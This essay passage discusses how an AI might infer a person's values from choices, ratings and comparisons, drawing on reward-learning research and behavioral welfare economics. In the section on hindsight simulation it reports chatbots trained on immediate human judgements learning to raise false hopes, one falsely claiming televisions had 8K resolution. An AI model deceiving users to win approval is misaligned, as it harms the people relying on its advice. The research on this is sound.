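Peterson also doubts that the resulting preferences are justified. Even if the gaps are filled and everything is consistent, the person may have no good reason to keep the preferences they started with. If Ana's first preferences were foolish, reasoning back and forth will only make the rest foolish too.

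In the Bayesian model, an initial preference is evidence, and the AI can overrule it. Suppose the AI knows that Ana believes the true odds and values life on medication at 60, and other evidence has made it 99 per cent sure that she doesn't mind operations. She then refuses surgery. This would be an unlikely slip, with a probability of 0.05, but a hidden dread was even more unlikely to begin with:

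$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.047}{0.99 \times 0.047 + 0.01 \times 0.731} = 0.86$$

The AI concludes with 86 per cent confidence that she made a mistake. If she refused again after a night's sleep, its confidence would fall to about 29 per cent, and the AI would have to take her dread seriously. Whether it keeps or discards her preference therefore depends on the evidence and isn't decided in advance.

This answers the doubt only partly. The AI overrules one of Ana's preferences based on her other preferences and on assumptions about how closely people's choices and ratings follow their values. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that her behaviour cannot justify those assumptions. Peterson was also asking what a person ought to prefer, whereas the model only estimates what Ana values. If all her values were foolish in the same way, even a perfect estimate of them would not show what she ought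 to prefer.

### How combined data can mislead

More data make a Bayesian more confident, even if its model is wrong. An AI that combines choices with ratings can therefore be more certain of a false conclusion than one that uses either alone.

Suppose Ana is content on medication and values that life at 95, but she rates it at 60 because she never rates anything above about 65. An AI that expects ratings to fall within about 10 points of the true value almost rules out the right explanation for her refusing surgery, which is that she is content on medication. When she adds, correctly, that surgery has a 90 per cent chance of success, the AI becomes 99.8 per cent confident that she dreads operations. It would have been only 54 per cent confident if it had used her refusal and stated belief without the rating. The mistake doesn't affect whether she should have surgery, but it would matter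 if a new pill offered an 80 per cent chance of a cure. The AI would recommend the pill because 80 is more than 60, and Ana would be giving up a life she values at 95.

Baur and colleagues avoid part of this problem by assuming less about ratings. They suppose that a person divides the range of possible values with a series of thresholds and reports which interval an outcome falls into. The probability of giving rating $k$ to a course of events with total reward $R$ is

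$$P(k \mid R) = F(\psi_k - R) - F(\psi_{k-1} - R)$$

where $\psi_{k-1}$ and $\psi_k$ are now the thresholds on either side of rating $k$, and $F$ is the S-shaped curve that also appears in the Bradley-Terry formula. The thresholds need not be evenly spaced. On a five-point scale, one person might give a 5 to anything above 70 and another only to something above 95. With this model, the AI could treat Ana's 60 as a high mark by her standards. But it would need to know where her thresholds are, either from her ratings of many other things or from calibration questions with known answers.

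Conflict between the two kinds of data can show that a model is wrong. In *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) imagine Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always chooses cake. A program that learns from her words and one that learns from her choices will confidently reach opposite conclusions about which she prefers, so at least one of them must be wrong. Alice may have mentioned toast to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation.

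Multiplying the likelihoods does not resolve this. If Ana's choices imply that life on medication is worth 95 to her, her ratings imply 60, and each estimate has a standard deviation of 10, the combined estimate is 77.5 with a standard deviation of about 7. The AI becomes more confident in a value that neither source supports. Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose that an AI should instead use a wider distribution that covers both estimates and the values in between. In another of their examples, Alice asks an assistant for the shortest flight, though she has usually bought cheap ones. The assistant should treat every reasonable trade-off between time and money as possible and check with her before booking.

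Retreating to a wider distribution makes an AI more cautious only when the sources disagree. Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the AI to act confidently when both sources favour the same behaviour, since it could otherwise do very little, but they acknowledge that this is a problem if both are wrong in the same way. Choices and ratings often share errors, because the same person produces both from the same beliefs. Ana rates life on medication at 60 because she does not realise how well patients get used to it. With accurate forecasts, she would rate it at 81. Her choices contain the same error, since she accepts a doctor's offer of an imaginary pill once its chance of working is above 60 per cent. An AI that treats her rating and her choice as independent measurements of her informed valuation will estimate that valuation at 60, with a standard deviation of about 7, and will regard 81 as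 almost impossible.

Asking her the same thing repeatedly makes matters worse if the AI assumes that the errors in her ratings are independent. Suppose her false forecast adds the same error to every rating, with a standard deviation of 8, and her mood adds an error that varies between ratings, with a standard deviation of 6. The total error in one rating then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{8^2 + 6^2} = 10$. After 25 ratings, the AI will estimate that their average is accurate to within about $10/\sqrt{25} = 2$ points. The true figure is $\sqrt{8^2 + 6^2/25}$, which is just over 8, and no number of further ratings would bring it below 8. The AI would do better to ask a few patients who have been on the medication for ten years, because their errors are less likely to be the same as hers.

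## Experiments with both kinds of data in AI training

Developers train AI systems on the judgements of people who compare two answers or two clips of a robot. These people often don't see what either option leads to, so they could be judging the results, the decision or both. Several research groups have tried to find out which they are judging, and whether judgements made later, numerical ratings or a mixture of sources would train better systems.

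### Comparing results or comparing decisions

When somebody says that one clip of a robot is better than another, most training methods assume that they are going by the total reward the robot collects in each clip. Researchers call this total the partial return, and use it as the clip's score in the Bradley-Terry formula. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead go by how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour, which they call regret. When chance plays no part,

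$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for step $t$, and $V^*(s)$ is the highest total reward still available from situation $s$. Suppose a van is five steps from its destination and each step has a reward of −1, so $V^*$ is −5 at the start. In one clip the van drives two steps towards the destination, and in another it drives two steps away from it. Both clips have a partial return of −2. But the first ends three steps from the destination, so its regret is $-5 - (-2 - 3) = 0$, and the second ends seven steps from it, so its regret is $-5 - (-2 - 7) = 4$.

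For tasks that involve chance, Knox and colleagues use a version that ignores luck:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

$Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ is the expected total reward from taking act $a_t$ and then acting as well as possible. Suppose that Ana does not mind operations and values life on medication at 60. Surgery is then worth 90 at the true odds, and the two accounts rank the possible histories differently:

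| History | Reward collected | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery, which works | 100 | 0 |
| Surgery, which fails | 0 | 0 |
| Medication | 60 | 30 |

A judge who goes by reward is comparing outcomes and prefers medication to the failed operation. If the judge goes by regret instead, they are comparing acts and prefer the failed operation, because surgery was the better decision.

Knox and colleagues tested the two accounts on people they hired online. Each person learned to steer a delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid. The instructions said that reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost $1 or $2. Coins added $1 and roadblocks subtracted $1. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 participants.

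The researchers scored each account by the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to people's answers, so lower is better. Guessing scores 0.69, partial return scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57. On a typical pair, regret still gave the chosen clip a probability of only about 0.57, compared with 0.54 for partial return. Among pairs with the same difference in reward, people tended to favour the clip that left the van better placed. But the van's moves involved no chance, so the study cannot show whether people would favour a good decision despite a bad result. The researchers had also told participants what everything was worth, so the study tested how people compare clips rather than how to discover what they value.

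The researchers then trained programs on the comparisons. With about 180 comparisons or more, programs based on either account learned to deliver almost perfectly. With about 90 or fewer, the regret-based programs reached that level more often, even though the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons only to help the partial-return programs. Without that batch, the partial-return programs did worse than moving at random.

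There is also a theoretical reason to prefer judges who go by regret. Suppose a safe act yields 0, and a gamble has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The gamble's expected value is $0.5 \times 11 - 0.5 \times 10 = 0.5$ if the prize is 11, and −0.5 if it is 9. In both cases, a judge who goes by reward and makes no mistakes ranks winning above the safe result and the safe result above losing, so these comparisons can't show whether to gamble. A judge who goes by regret prefers the gamble, win or lose, when the prize is 11, and the safe act when it is 9. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons by regret always reveal the best behaviour.

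The proof covers only the best behaviour at the present odds, but extrapolation also requires knowing what to do when the odds change. At the present odds, a judge who goes by regret prefers the gamble whether the prize is 11 or 50. If the chance of winning fell to 0.4, the gamble would be worth $0.4 \times 11 - 0.6 \times 10 = -1.6$ with the smaller prize and 14 with the larger. The judge's earlier comparisons would be the same in both cases, so they wouldn't show whether to take the gamble at the new odds. The judge must also know the odds and recognise good decisions, so any mistaken beliefs will affect the comparisons.

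### Mistaking regret for reward

Partial return remains popular because it is simpler and much research builds on it, according to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). If people go by regret, programs that assume partial return learn the wrong quantity, one that gives the best act in every situation a score of 0 and worse acts negative scores, however good or bad the situation is. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) worked out the consequences of this error in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*.

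The mistake does no harm if the scores are perfect, because no total can be higher than 0 and a program reaches 0 by always taking the best act. But comparisons between clips of equal length stay the same if we add a constant to the score of every step, so learned scores can be too high or too low overall. In the van example, the correct scores are 0 for a step towards the destination and −2 for a step away. If we add 1.5 to each, they become 1.5 and −0.5, and shuttling back and forth earns a point every two steps. The van stops earning points when it arrives, so a program that maximises its total will never deliver anything.

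Scores that are too low instead make a program finish as soon as it can, even when it should continue. Knox and colleagues compared programs that maximise the total score with programs that take the highest-scoring act at each step. The two kinds of program performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those the bias towards or against finishing predicted which would do better. Adding steps that score zero after the end of each task reduced the bias but did not remove it.

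In the 2023 paper, Knox and colleagues also offer a new explanation of how chat assistants learn from comparisons. Developers usually train a model to maximise the score of each answer separately, ignoring its effect on the rest of the conversation. They find this hard to justify if the scores are rewards, but it makes sense if the scores measure regret, because the judge has already allowed for what each answer will lead to.

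On this explanation, however, the scores depend on the judge's forecasts. A judge who knows the true odds will give 0 to advising Ana to have surgery and −30 to advising medication. A judge who thinks surgery works half the time will give −10 to surgery and 0 to medication. The reward model learns these scores but not the odds behind them or the value of a recovery, so an AI that later discovers the judge was wrong cannot recalculate them. Knox and colleagues mention that a true reward function may generalise better when the consequences of acts change, but learning one from comparisons based on regret is much harder in a task as complicated as conversation.

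### Judging after the results are known

A judge who has seen the results does not need to forecast them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, therefore simulate what happens after a person takes a chatbot's advice, and ask for a judgement only then. They call the method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. In simplified form, the two ways of judging a conversation are

$$\text{at once: } \sum_s P_{\text{judge}}(s)\,U(s) \qquad\qquad \text{in hindsight: } \sum_s P_{\text{simulator}}(s)\,U(s)$$

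where $s$ is a state of the world and $U(s)$ is the utility to the user of what follows. The utilities are the same in both, and only the beliefs differ. This is also what happens when an AI extrapolates by correcting Ana's odds, so hindsight simulation is a small step in the same direction.

Liang and colleagues were mainly concerned about deception. A chatbot's answers can change what the judge expects, so training on immediate judgements rewards answers that raise false hopes. If the simulator is not given the answers, they cannot change its predictions. This removes the chatbot's incentive to mislead even when the simulator is inaccurate. But a simulator that gave surgery an even chance of success would still mislead the judges about Ana's treatment.

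The main experiment was about shopping, and others were about choosing restaurants and university courses. A customer needed a product with a certain feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and had to ask a chatbot which of three products had it. The researchers set the customer's true utility at 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the feature. For buying a product with the feature, the utility was the lowest price among such products divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid \$500 when a \$400 product also had the feature scored 0.8.

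Another language model played the customer and the judge, and supplied 10,000 comparisons between pairs of conversations for training. Both immediate and hindsight comparisons are preferences over the chatbot's acts, but for hindsight comparisons the judge is also given the outcome of the purchase. As training on immediate judgements continued, the judge's satisfaction ratings rose while true utility fell below zero. One chatbot trained this way falsely claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, while one trained with hindsight correctly answered that none did.

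Liang and colleagues then tested the finished chatbots on 200 people. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 immediately after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate judgements | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
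| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret, measured by returns | 64% | 23% |

People's first ratings differed little between a chatbot that served them well and one that served them badly. Buying and returning a product are acts, while the second rating is closer to outcome-value data because most people gave it after seeing the result. The chatbot trained with hindsight also did better outside shopping, with an average accuracy of 0.50 on a set of tests for false statements, compared with 0.43 for the one trained on immediate judgements and 0.44 for the original model.

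The researchers assigned the participants their requirements, and anyone can check whether a television has 8K resolution. Simulating Ana's life on medication would be much harder, because it would require predicting how well she would get used to her illness. Liang and colleagues accept that longer and more complicated chains of events will need more elaborate simulations.

Chance causes a further difficulty. Nine in ten surgical patients recover, so judges who compare simulated results without error will prefer surgery to medication nine times in ten, whether patients value life on medication at 60 or 95. Yet surgery is the better treatment only if they value it at 60. To tell the two cases apart, judges would have to say how much better or worse each result is.

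### Putting a price on a better answer

When developers add up comparisons across different questions, they count small and large improvements equally. Suppose one language model corrects a dangerous error in a medical answer, and another improves the style of two harmless answers. The second model wins two comparisons to one, although most people would rather have the first. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove that no training method using only such comparisons can always select the best model.

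In their proof, two people agree about which answer to every question is better but disagree about which questions matter most, so they prefer different models overall. Their comparisons are identical, so any method that uses only comparisons must select the same model for both, which will be the wrong model for one of them. Bradley-Terry scores do not solve the problem, because they depend on how often people prefer one answer to another, and nearly everyone would reject both a misspelt answer and a dangerous one. Most datasets also contain only one comparison for each pair of answers, which is too few to show how often people would prefer each.

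Whitfill and Slocum instead asked people how much they would pay to replace one answer with a better one. Five people priced more than 25,000 pairs, which took about 6 to 10 per cent longer than just choosing the better answer. A program then looks for scores whose differences match the stated payments as closely as possible:

$$\min_r \sum_i \big(r(x_i, y_i') - r(x_i, y_i) - w_i\big)^2$$

Here $x_i$ is a question, $y_i$ and $y_i'$ are two answers to it, and $w_i$ is what the person would pay to get $y_i'$ instead of $y_i$, though nobody paid anything.

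The most informative experiment used pairs of models that differed on only three questions, so that people could say which model they preferred overall. In 401 trials, training on prices selected a model that the person judged at least as good as the alternative 90 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for training on comparisons. In the 48 trials where the two methods selected different models, the figures were 92 per cent for prices and 33 per cent for comparisons. This is good evidence that people can report how much a difference matters to them, and that these reports provide information that their choices alone do not.

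In a second experiment, an existing reward model replaced people as the source of training data. It supplied exact score differences between answers for one method and only which answer was better for the other. Training on the differences raised the average score by 50 per cent more than training on the comparisons did. This is a best case, because the score differences contained no errors and the same reward model scored the results.

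The third experiment trained a chat model on the real prices, with smaller effects:

| Test | Trained on comparisons | Trained on prices |
|---|---|---|
| Produced the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, with pairs weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, where the answers differed in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, where the answers differed in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on a standard test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

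The model trained on prices gave answers with more substance and less style, as Whitfill and Slocum had intended. Its answers were not preferred more often overall, and both models lost almost every comparison with GPT-4.

The proof treats each question as a state, each answer as an outcome and each language model as an act. This is a reasonable way to choose between models, but in Ana's case the AI's answer is an act, and its outcome comes later. Suppose a rater values each point of Ana's utility at £1. If the rater knows the true odds, replacing "stay on medication" with "have surgery" is worth £30. If the rater thinks surgery works half the time, replacing "have surgery" with "stay on medication" is worth £10. Both prices depend on the rater's beliefs, and neither shows how much a recovery is worth.

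Ratings of answers have the same limitation. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), an earlier project, combined numerical ratings of how helpful an answer is with preferences between two answers. Both concern what the AI did, so such a project supplies data on the value of outcomes only if the raters know how the advice turned out.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and named values

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined demonstrations with comparisons. The researchers first trained programs to imitate people playing video games. They then learned a reward function from comparisons between clips of play, so that the programs could become better than the players they had copied. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. The demonstrations recorded acts, and the clips also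 showed some of their results. The researchers measured success by the game's own score, so the test was objective but did not involve discovering human values.

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a list of named values, such as efficiency and sustainability. A program learns how well each option serves each value from experts' comparisons. It then learns how much weight a particular person gives each value from that person's choices. Ana's case needed a similar division, with other patients' reports showing how happy she would become and her own choices showing how much happiness matters to her compared with control.

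Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give the example of two driving routes. One goes through a congested city centre and is quicker but uses more fuel:

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total if efficiency counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | $2 \times (-1.8) - 2.0 = -5.6$ |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | $2 \times (-2.1) - 1.2 = -5.4$ |

A driver who cares twice as much about efficiency should still take the motorway, because the saving in fuel makes up for the lost time. To see what a choice reveals, let $w$ be the weight on efficiency and $1 - w$ the weight on sustainability. The motorway is better when

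$$-2.1w - 1.2(1-w) > -1.8w - 2.0(1-w)$$

which is true when $w$ is below about 0.73. Taking the motorway therefore shows only that efficiency counts for less than about 2.7 times as much as sustainability. Choices between other routes would narrow the range.

The researchers tried the method in two simulations, one about firefighters and one on a road network modelled on Shanghai's. In the road simulation, the weights were hard to learn because the values were correlated. If the quickest route usually also burns the least fuel, a driver who takes it may care about saving time or saving fuel.

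The method depends on strong assumptions. One is that everyone means roughly the same thing by each value. If one person thinks fairness is equal work and another thinks it is give and take, the program may treat their disagreement as a difference in weights. The method also assumes that people add up their weighted values and choose the option with the highest total. Some participants in the kidney study that Cousins and colleagues discuss instead only counted how many features favoured each patient.

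For extrapolation, the most important assumption is that drivers know what each route involves. Suppose a driver gives efficiency and sustainability equal weight but goes through the city because they don't know about the congestion. A program built on the assumption that they did know will infer that they give efficiency more than 2.7 times as much weight as sustainability. It will then keep recommending the city route, just as a program trained on the choices of the commuter with the old map would keep recommending the slower bus.

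### Predicting a change of mind

Researchers could test for this error by predicting what people will do once they know more. They could recruit patients who face a real choice between treatments, record their choices, ratings and stated beliefs, and predict what each patient would choose if they knew the true odds. They would then tell the patients the odds and see who changed their mind. A useful method would have to identify which patients will switch and predict more accurately than assuming nobody will.

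None of these experiments had that aim, though the study of shoppers came close. Its participants gave ratings before and after learning the facts, so the researchers could have tried to predict the second rating from the first and the participants' choices. Even a successful prediction would have shown only how ratings change when a simple factual error is corrected. Yudkowsky's hunter-gatherer Fred would need years of teaching before anyone could check a prediction against his answer, and the teaching itself might change what he values.

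## What to do when choices and outcome values conflict

Suppose an AI has good data of both kinds about Ana, and her choices favour one treatment while her values for the outcomes favour another. To work out what she would want after more thought, it has to decide which of her judgements to correct, and that depends on what caused the conflict. There are at least four possible causes:

| Cause of the conflict | A case |
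|---|---|
| A false belief | Someone drinks a glass of poison, thinking it is water |
| An error of reasoning or self-control | Someone turns down a good investment because they don't understand compound interest |
| A valuation that shifts with the reference point | Someone would not pay £5 for a mug, but would refuse to sell the same mug for £5 if they owned it |
| A value placed on the act itself | Someone turns down a better job because they promised to stay |

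An AI that extrapolates human values should correct false beliefs and reasoning errors, because these stop people from getting what they value. People disagree about whether it should correct shifting valuations, and about whether there is anything to correct when someone values an act for its own sake.

### Mistakes about what an act leads to

In *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, Loeb (1995) imagines being thirsty and reaching for a glass without knowing that it contains poison. If he learned what was in it, he would no longer want to drink it. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) gives the example of a woman who longs to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. Getting what she wants would not be good for her.

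The economist Douglas Bernheim explains why an AI can correct such desires and still defer to the person. He separates direct judgements, about things people care about for their own sake, from indirect judgements, about ways of getting them. In his example, Norma must choose between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She takes the yellow box because she misremembers it as containing bananas. Her judgement about the boxes is wrong, but her liking for bananas is not. Bernheim argues that research on irrationality casts doubt on many indirect judgements but on no direct ones. When critics claim that people like something too much, they are usually talking about indirect judgements, or just disagreeing about what makes a life good.

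This distinction also helps answer an objection from the philosopher David Enoch, which a commenter quotes under Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*. If the time were whatever a watch showed, people would have no reason to charge its battery. Likewise, if things are good for Ana only because she wants them, it is unclear why an AI should improve her wants before acting on them. In Norma's case, correcting her want for the yellow box serves her want for bananas, which is the only reason she wants the box. But this justifies correcting only indirect judgements, and an AI that changed her liking for bananas would need a different argument.

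People can also know all the facts and still work out the consequences wrongly. Bernheim describes an asset in which \$10 earns 6 per cent a day, compounded for 15 days. It pays $10 \times 1.06^{15} \approx 24$ dollars. Someone who forgets that interest earns interest will expect only \$19. If this person would pay up to \$15 for a plain promise of \$24 in 15 days, but only \$12 for the same asset described by its interest rate, their choices conflict.

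Errors of self-control are harder to identify. A common model in economics adds a special discount $\beta$, a number below 1, to everything that is not happening now:

$$U = u_0 + \beta\,(u_1 + u_2 + \dots)$$

Here $u_0$ is how good today is and $u_1$ is how good tomorrow is. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5, and drinking wine at a party makes this evening better for Norma by 10 and tomorrow worse by 15. She drinks at the party, because $10 - 0.5 \times 15 = 2.5$. If she could commit the day before, she would choose soda, because both effects would be in the future and $0.5 \times (10 - 15) = -2.5$.

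Economists often treat $\beta$ as a bias and the earlier choice as the correct one. Bernheim objects that the model fits the opposite reading equally well. Perhaps people are happiest living in the moment and think too much when they plan ahead. He points out that people near death tend to regret having worked too hard, and he suspects that economists who favour the long view are successful workaholics. Norma's choices show that two of her judgements conflict, but they don't show which one is mistaken. An AI should correct failures of self-control, but it needs more evidence than this conflict to conclude that a failure has occurred.

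### Gains and losses

According to prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, people judge results as gains or losses from some reference point, and losses count for about twice as much as gains of the same size. Suppose a new pill offers Ana a 70 per cent chance of full recovery and a 30 per cent chance of the outcome of failed surgery. With her usual values of 100, 60 and 0, the pill is worth 70 and life on medication 60. If she doubles all losses, her choice depends on what she compares the results with:

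| Reference point | Life on medication | The pill | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her present life (60) | 0 | $0.7 \times 40 - 0.3 \times 2 \times 60 = -8$ | Medication |
| Full health (100) | $-2 \times 40 = -80$ | $-0.3 \times 2 \times 100 = -60$ | The pill |

A salesman who reminded her of her healthy years could charge her a small fee to switch to the pill. If he then reminded her of what she had to lose, he could charge her another fee to switch back.

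In a comment on LessWrong, Yudkowsky argued that an AI must remove this inconsistency before it can construe a person's volition, because a volition needs a consistent utility function. The AI must somehow turn evaluations of gains and losses into evaluations of outcomes. In Ana's case, it must give recovery itself a fixed value instead of recording that she likes a gain of 40.

He did not say how to do this, and there is more than one way. Measured from Ana's present life, a failed treatment counts as −120, medication as 0 and recovery as 40. On a scale from 0 to 100, this puts medication $120/160$ of the way up, at 75, which is better than the pill's 70, so Ana should refuse the pill. Measured from full health, the three outcomes count as −200, −80 and 0, which puts medication $120/200$ of the way up, at 60, so she should take the pill. Both scales are consistent, and the AI could also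 get 60 by ignoring the extra weight on losses.

The transformation may also discard something that matters. If the pill fails, Ana will grieve for the life she had. Yudkowsky's proposal can account for her grief, because he would give the construed volition an accurate model of how the real person reacts. The AI could then count the grief as part of the outcome. This may not cover attachments that don't depend on feelings. Most parents would not swap their child for a slightly more gifted one, even if they were guaranteed never to miss the first. An AI that valued each outcome by its general qualities would treat this loyalty as a bias.

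Ratings can also shift with the reference point. Most people expect they would be extremely unhappy after a colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel through an opening in the abdomen, yet patients who have had one report being about as happy as everyone else. But Bernheim notes that many of the same patients would pay large sums to reverse the operation. He thinks it more likely that they have changed what they mean by a middling score, and that some are reluctant to admit to being sad, than that they have adapted better than people expect.

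This could affect how an AI corrects Ana's forecasts. Suppose long-term patients rate their happiness at 95, but Ana would call the same life a 70. With weights of 0.6 on happiness and 0.4 on control, life on medication is worth $0.6 \times 70 + 0.4 \times 60 = 66$ to her instead of 81. The pill is worth 70, so she should keep her medication if the correct figure is 81 and take the pill if it is 66. Calibration questions might show how patients use the scale. But Bernheim argues that, without further assumptions, even perfect data on ratings cannot separate a change in well-being from a change in how people use the numbers.

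Reference points also make it too easy to explain away a choice. In a 1997 study, Colin Camerer and colleagues concluded that taxi drivers work towards a daily income target, and so go home early on good days. This explanation assumes that the target is for income, not leisure, and that drivers consider each day separately. Bernheim shows that if the target is for leisure instead, the same theory usually predicts longer hours on good days. Later researchers have also disputed the 1997 finding. An AI that could choose any reference point could dismiss any choice as a distortion, so it would need independent evidence of what Ana is comparing her options with.

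### Acts that matter in themselves

Suppose tests show that surgery is certain to cure Ana. She could have it today, but she has promised her daughter, who is abroad for another month, to wait for her return. Ana values recovery today at 100 and recovery in a month at 95. She understands both outcomes and waits because she wants to keep her promise. An AI that knew only the two values would treat her choice as a small mistake.

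The economist Amartya Sen argued that the act of choosing can matter in this way. In one of his examples, a guest at a garden party would most like to sit in the comfortable chair but would not rush to take it, though he is delighted if the host leads him to it. In another, someone takes an apple when the bowl contains two but leaves it for somebody else when there is only one. A theory in which people care only about which fruit they end up with cannot explain both choices, because it would have to rank an apple above nothing in one case and below nothing in the other. Sen therefore distinguished the bare result from a fuller description that includes how it came about.

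Philosophers use "consequentialising" to mean rewriting such values as values of outcomes. In Ana's case, the AI could replace "recovery today" with "recovery today after breaking a promise", which might be worth only 80 to her. Waiting, at 95, would then be the best option. Peterson's practice of assigning utilities to pairs of an act and a state already allows this. However, the AI must record that Ana cares about keeping her own promises. If it recorded that she values kept promises in general, it might break her promise so that two strangers would keep theirs.

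Redescribing outcomes has a cost. If taking the last apple is a different outcome from taking one of two, the guest's choices no longer conflict. But as with the Allais lotteries, an AI could explain away any pattern of choice like this, so none would ever count against its account of a person. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, shows that the damage goes further, because even perfectly consistent choices may then reveal nothing about what is good for the chooser. He considers a person whose well-being has the form

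$$u = f(x) - \alpha\,\big[\max_{y \in X} g(y) - g(x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the option the person takes from the available set $X$, $f(x)$ is how good it is for them, $g(x)$ is how virtuous it is, and $\alpha$ is the strength of their guilt at not choosing the most virtuous option.

Suppose this person can split a prize of £100 with a partner or keep it all. Apart from guilt, splitting is worth 50 and keeping it all is worth 70. Guilt from choosing to keep it all takes off 100, which leaves that choice worth −30, so the person splits the prize. If somebody else handed them the whole £100, there would be no other option to feel guilty about rejecting, and it would be worth 70. Now suppose that keeping it all were worth only 30 apart from guilt. The person would make the same choices, but being handed all the money would leave them worse off than splitting it. It would not help to ask whether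 they would like somebody else to impose the selfish division, since agreeing might make them feel just as guilty.

An AI that acts on people's behalf is often in the position of this other person. If it booked Ana's operation for today without asking her, she might feel relieved of the promise, or she might feel that the AI had made her break it. Her past choices could not show which she would feel, but outcome-value questions might, provided that they describe how each outcome comes about. Bernheim accepts that researchers probably have to ask people whether they care about such things, though he does not trust the answers to show how much they care.

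His practical advice is to assume, where possible, that people do not care about the experience of choosing. Otherwise their choices give a planner no guidance. If Norman cares about ordering his own lunch as well as eating it, his orders do not show whether he would be better off with a salad or a sandwich when somebody else orders for him. The assumption may do little harm when an economist compares two taxes. It would be riskier for an AI that can take over large parts of a person's life, because the AI would not count it as a loss when people stopped making decisions they value making.

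### Respecting choices unless there is evidence of a mistake

Many economists define a mistake as a choice that goes against a person's true preferences. They then infer those preferences from the choices that are not mistakes, which is circular. Bernheim tries to avoid this circularity with an example from his work with Antonio Rangel. American visitors to London are sometimes injured because they look left before stepping into the road, although they know the traffic comes from the right. Anyone who pulled such a visitor back would expect the visitor to be grateful.

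Bernheim defines a choice as a mistake if the person misunderstood the options or their consequences, given the information available to them, and would choose something else from the same options in a setting where they did not misunderstand. The definition doesn't refer to true preferences, so an observer can test whether a choice is a mistake with factual questions, measurements of attention and further choices.

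In another example, Norma has just taken a physics test and will pay \$60 for a ticket that pays \$100 if she passed. She says she passed 70 per cent of her past science tests, but she actually passed 90 per cent. When reminded of this, she will pay \$80. Her first valuation was therefore a mistake, and if she turned down the ticket at \$70, she lost \$10 of value. The observer can conclude this without knowing her true chance of passing, or whether money would be worth more to her after a failure. State-dependent utility prevents an observer from working out beliefs from bets alone, but this method avoids the problem because the observer sees her informed choice instead of calculating it.

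Some choices may still conflict after the mistakes are removed. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose ranking one option above another only if the person never chooses the lower one when the higher one is available. If someone asks for \$3 for an object in one setting and \$5 in another, and neither is a mistake, an observer can conclude only that the object is worth between \$3 and \$5 to them.

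The rule can handle Arbital's example of a diner who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Suppose the diner picks onions when all three are available. Then they never choose pineapple when they could have onions, or mushrooms when they could have pineapple, so the rule ranks onions above pineapple and pineapple above mushrooms. It leaves onions and mushrooms unranked, because the diner chooses mushrooms when those are the only two options but onions when pineapple is also available. This removes the loop and makes onions the only topping not ranked below another. But if only onions and mushrooms were available, an AI couldn't use the rule to choose between them.

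Bernheim requires strong evidence before calling a choice a mistake. Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft found that shoppers bought less when price labels included sales tax than when the shop added it at the till. When the researchers asked shoppers about the tax, most knew about it. Perhaps labels that include tax make people think harder about handing money to the government, which is not a misunderstanding. Bernheim therefore considers it unproven that shoppers mistakenly overlook the tax when it is added at the till.

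He also found that teaching people does not always correct their mistakes. With Sandro Ambuehl and Annamaria Lusardi, he taught people about compound interest and compared what they would pay for assets described plainly and assets described with an interest rate. The lessons improved their knowledge, and they began to offer more for assets with compound interest, as they should. But their decisions were no better overall, because they raised their offers indiscriminately, in response to the motivational parts of the lessons rather than the substance. Likewise, if an AI taught Ana about surgery and then followed her new choice, that choice might reflect the AI's rhetoric rather than what she had learned.

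Under this approach, choices take priority over ratings even when neither is a mistake. Bernheim doubts that people carry around a complete set of preferences. He thinks they weigh up the many parts of their experience only when they have to, and may weigh them differently each time. A choice and a rating can then conflict without either being wrong about a preference the person already had. Norma might say at a party that wine would make her happier than soda, but choose soda because she has to drive home. Bernheim trusts the choice because she weighed things up in order to select an option, which is also what a planner has to do for her. He would use ratings to predict informed choices that nobody has observed, combining several kinds of rating instead of looking for the one that measures well-being correctly.

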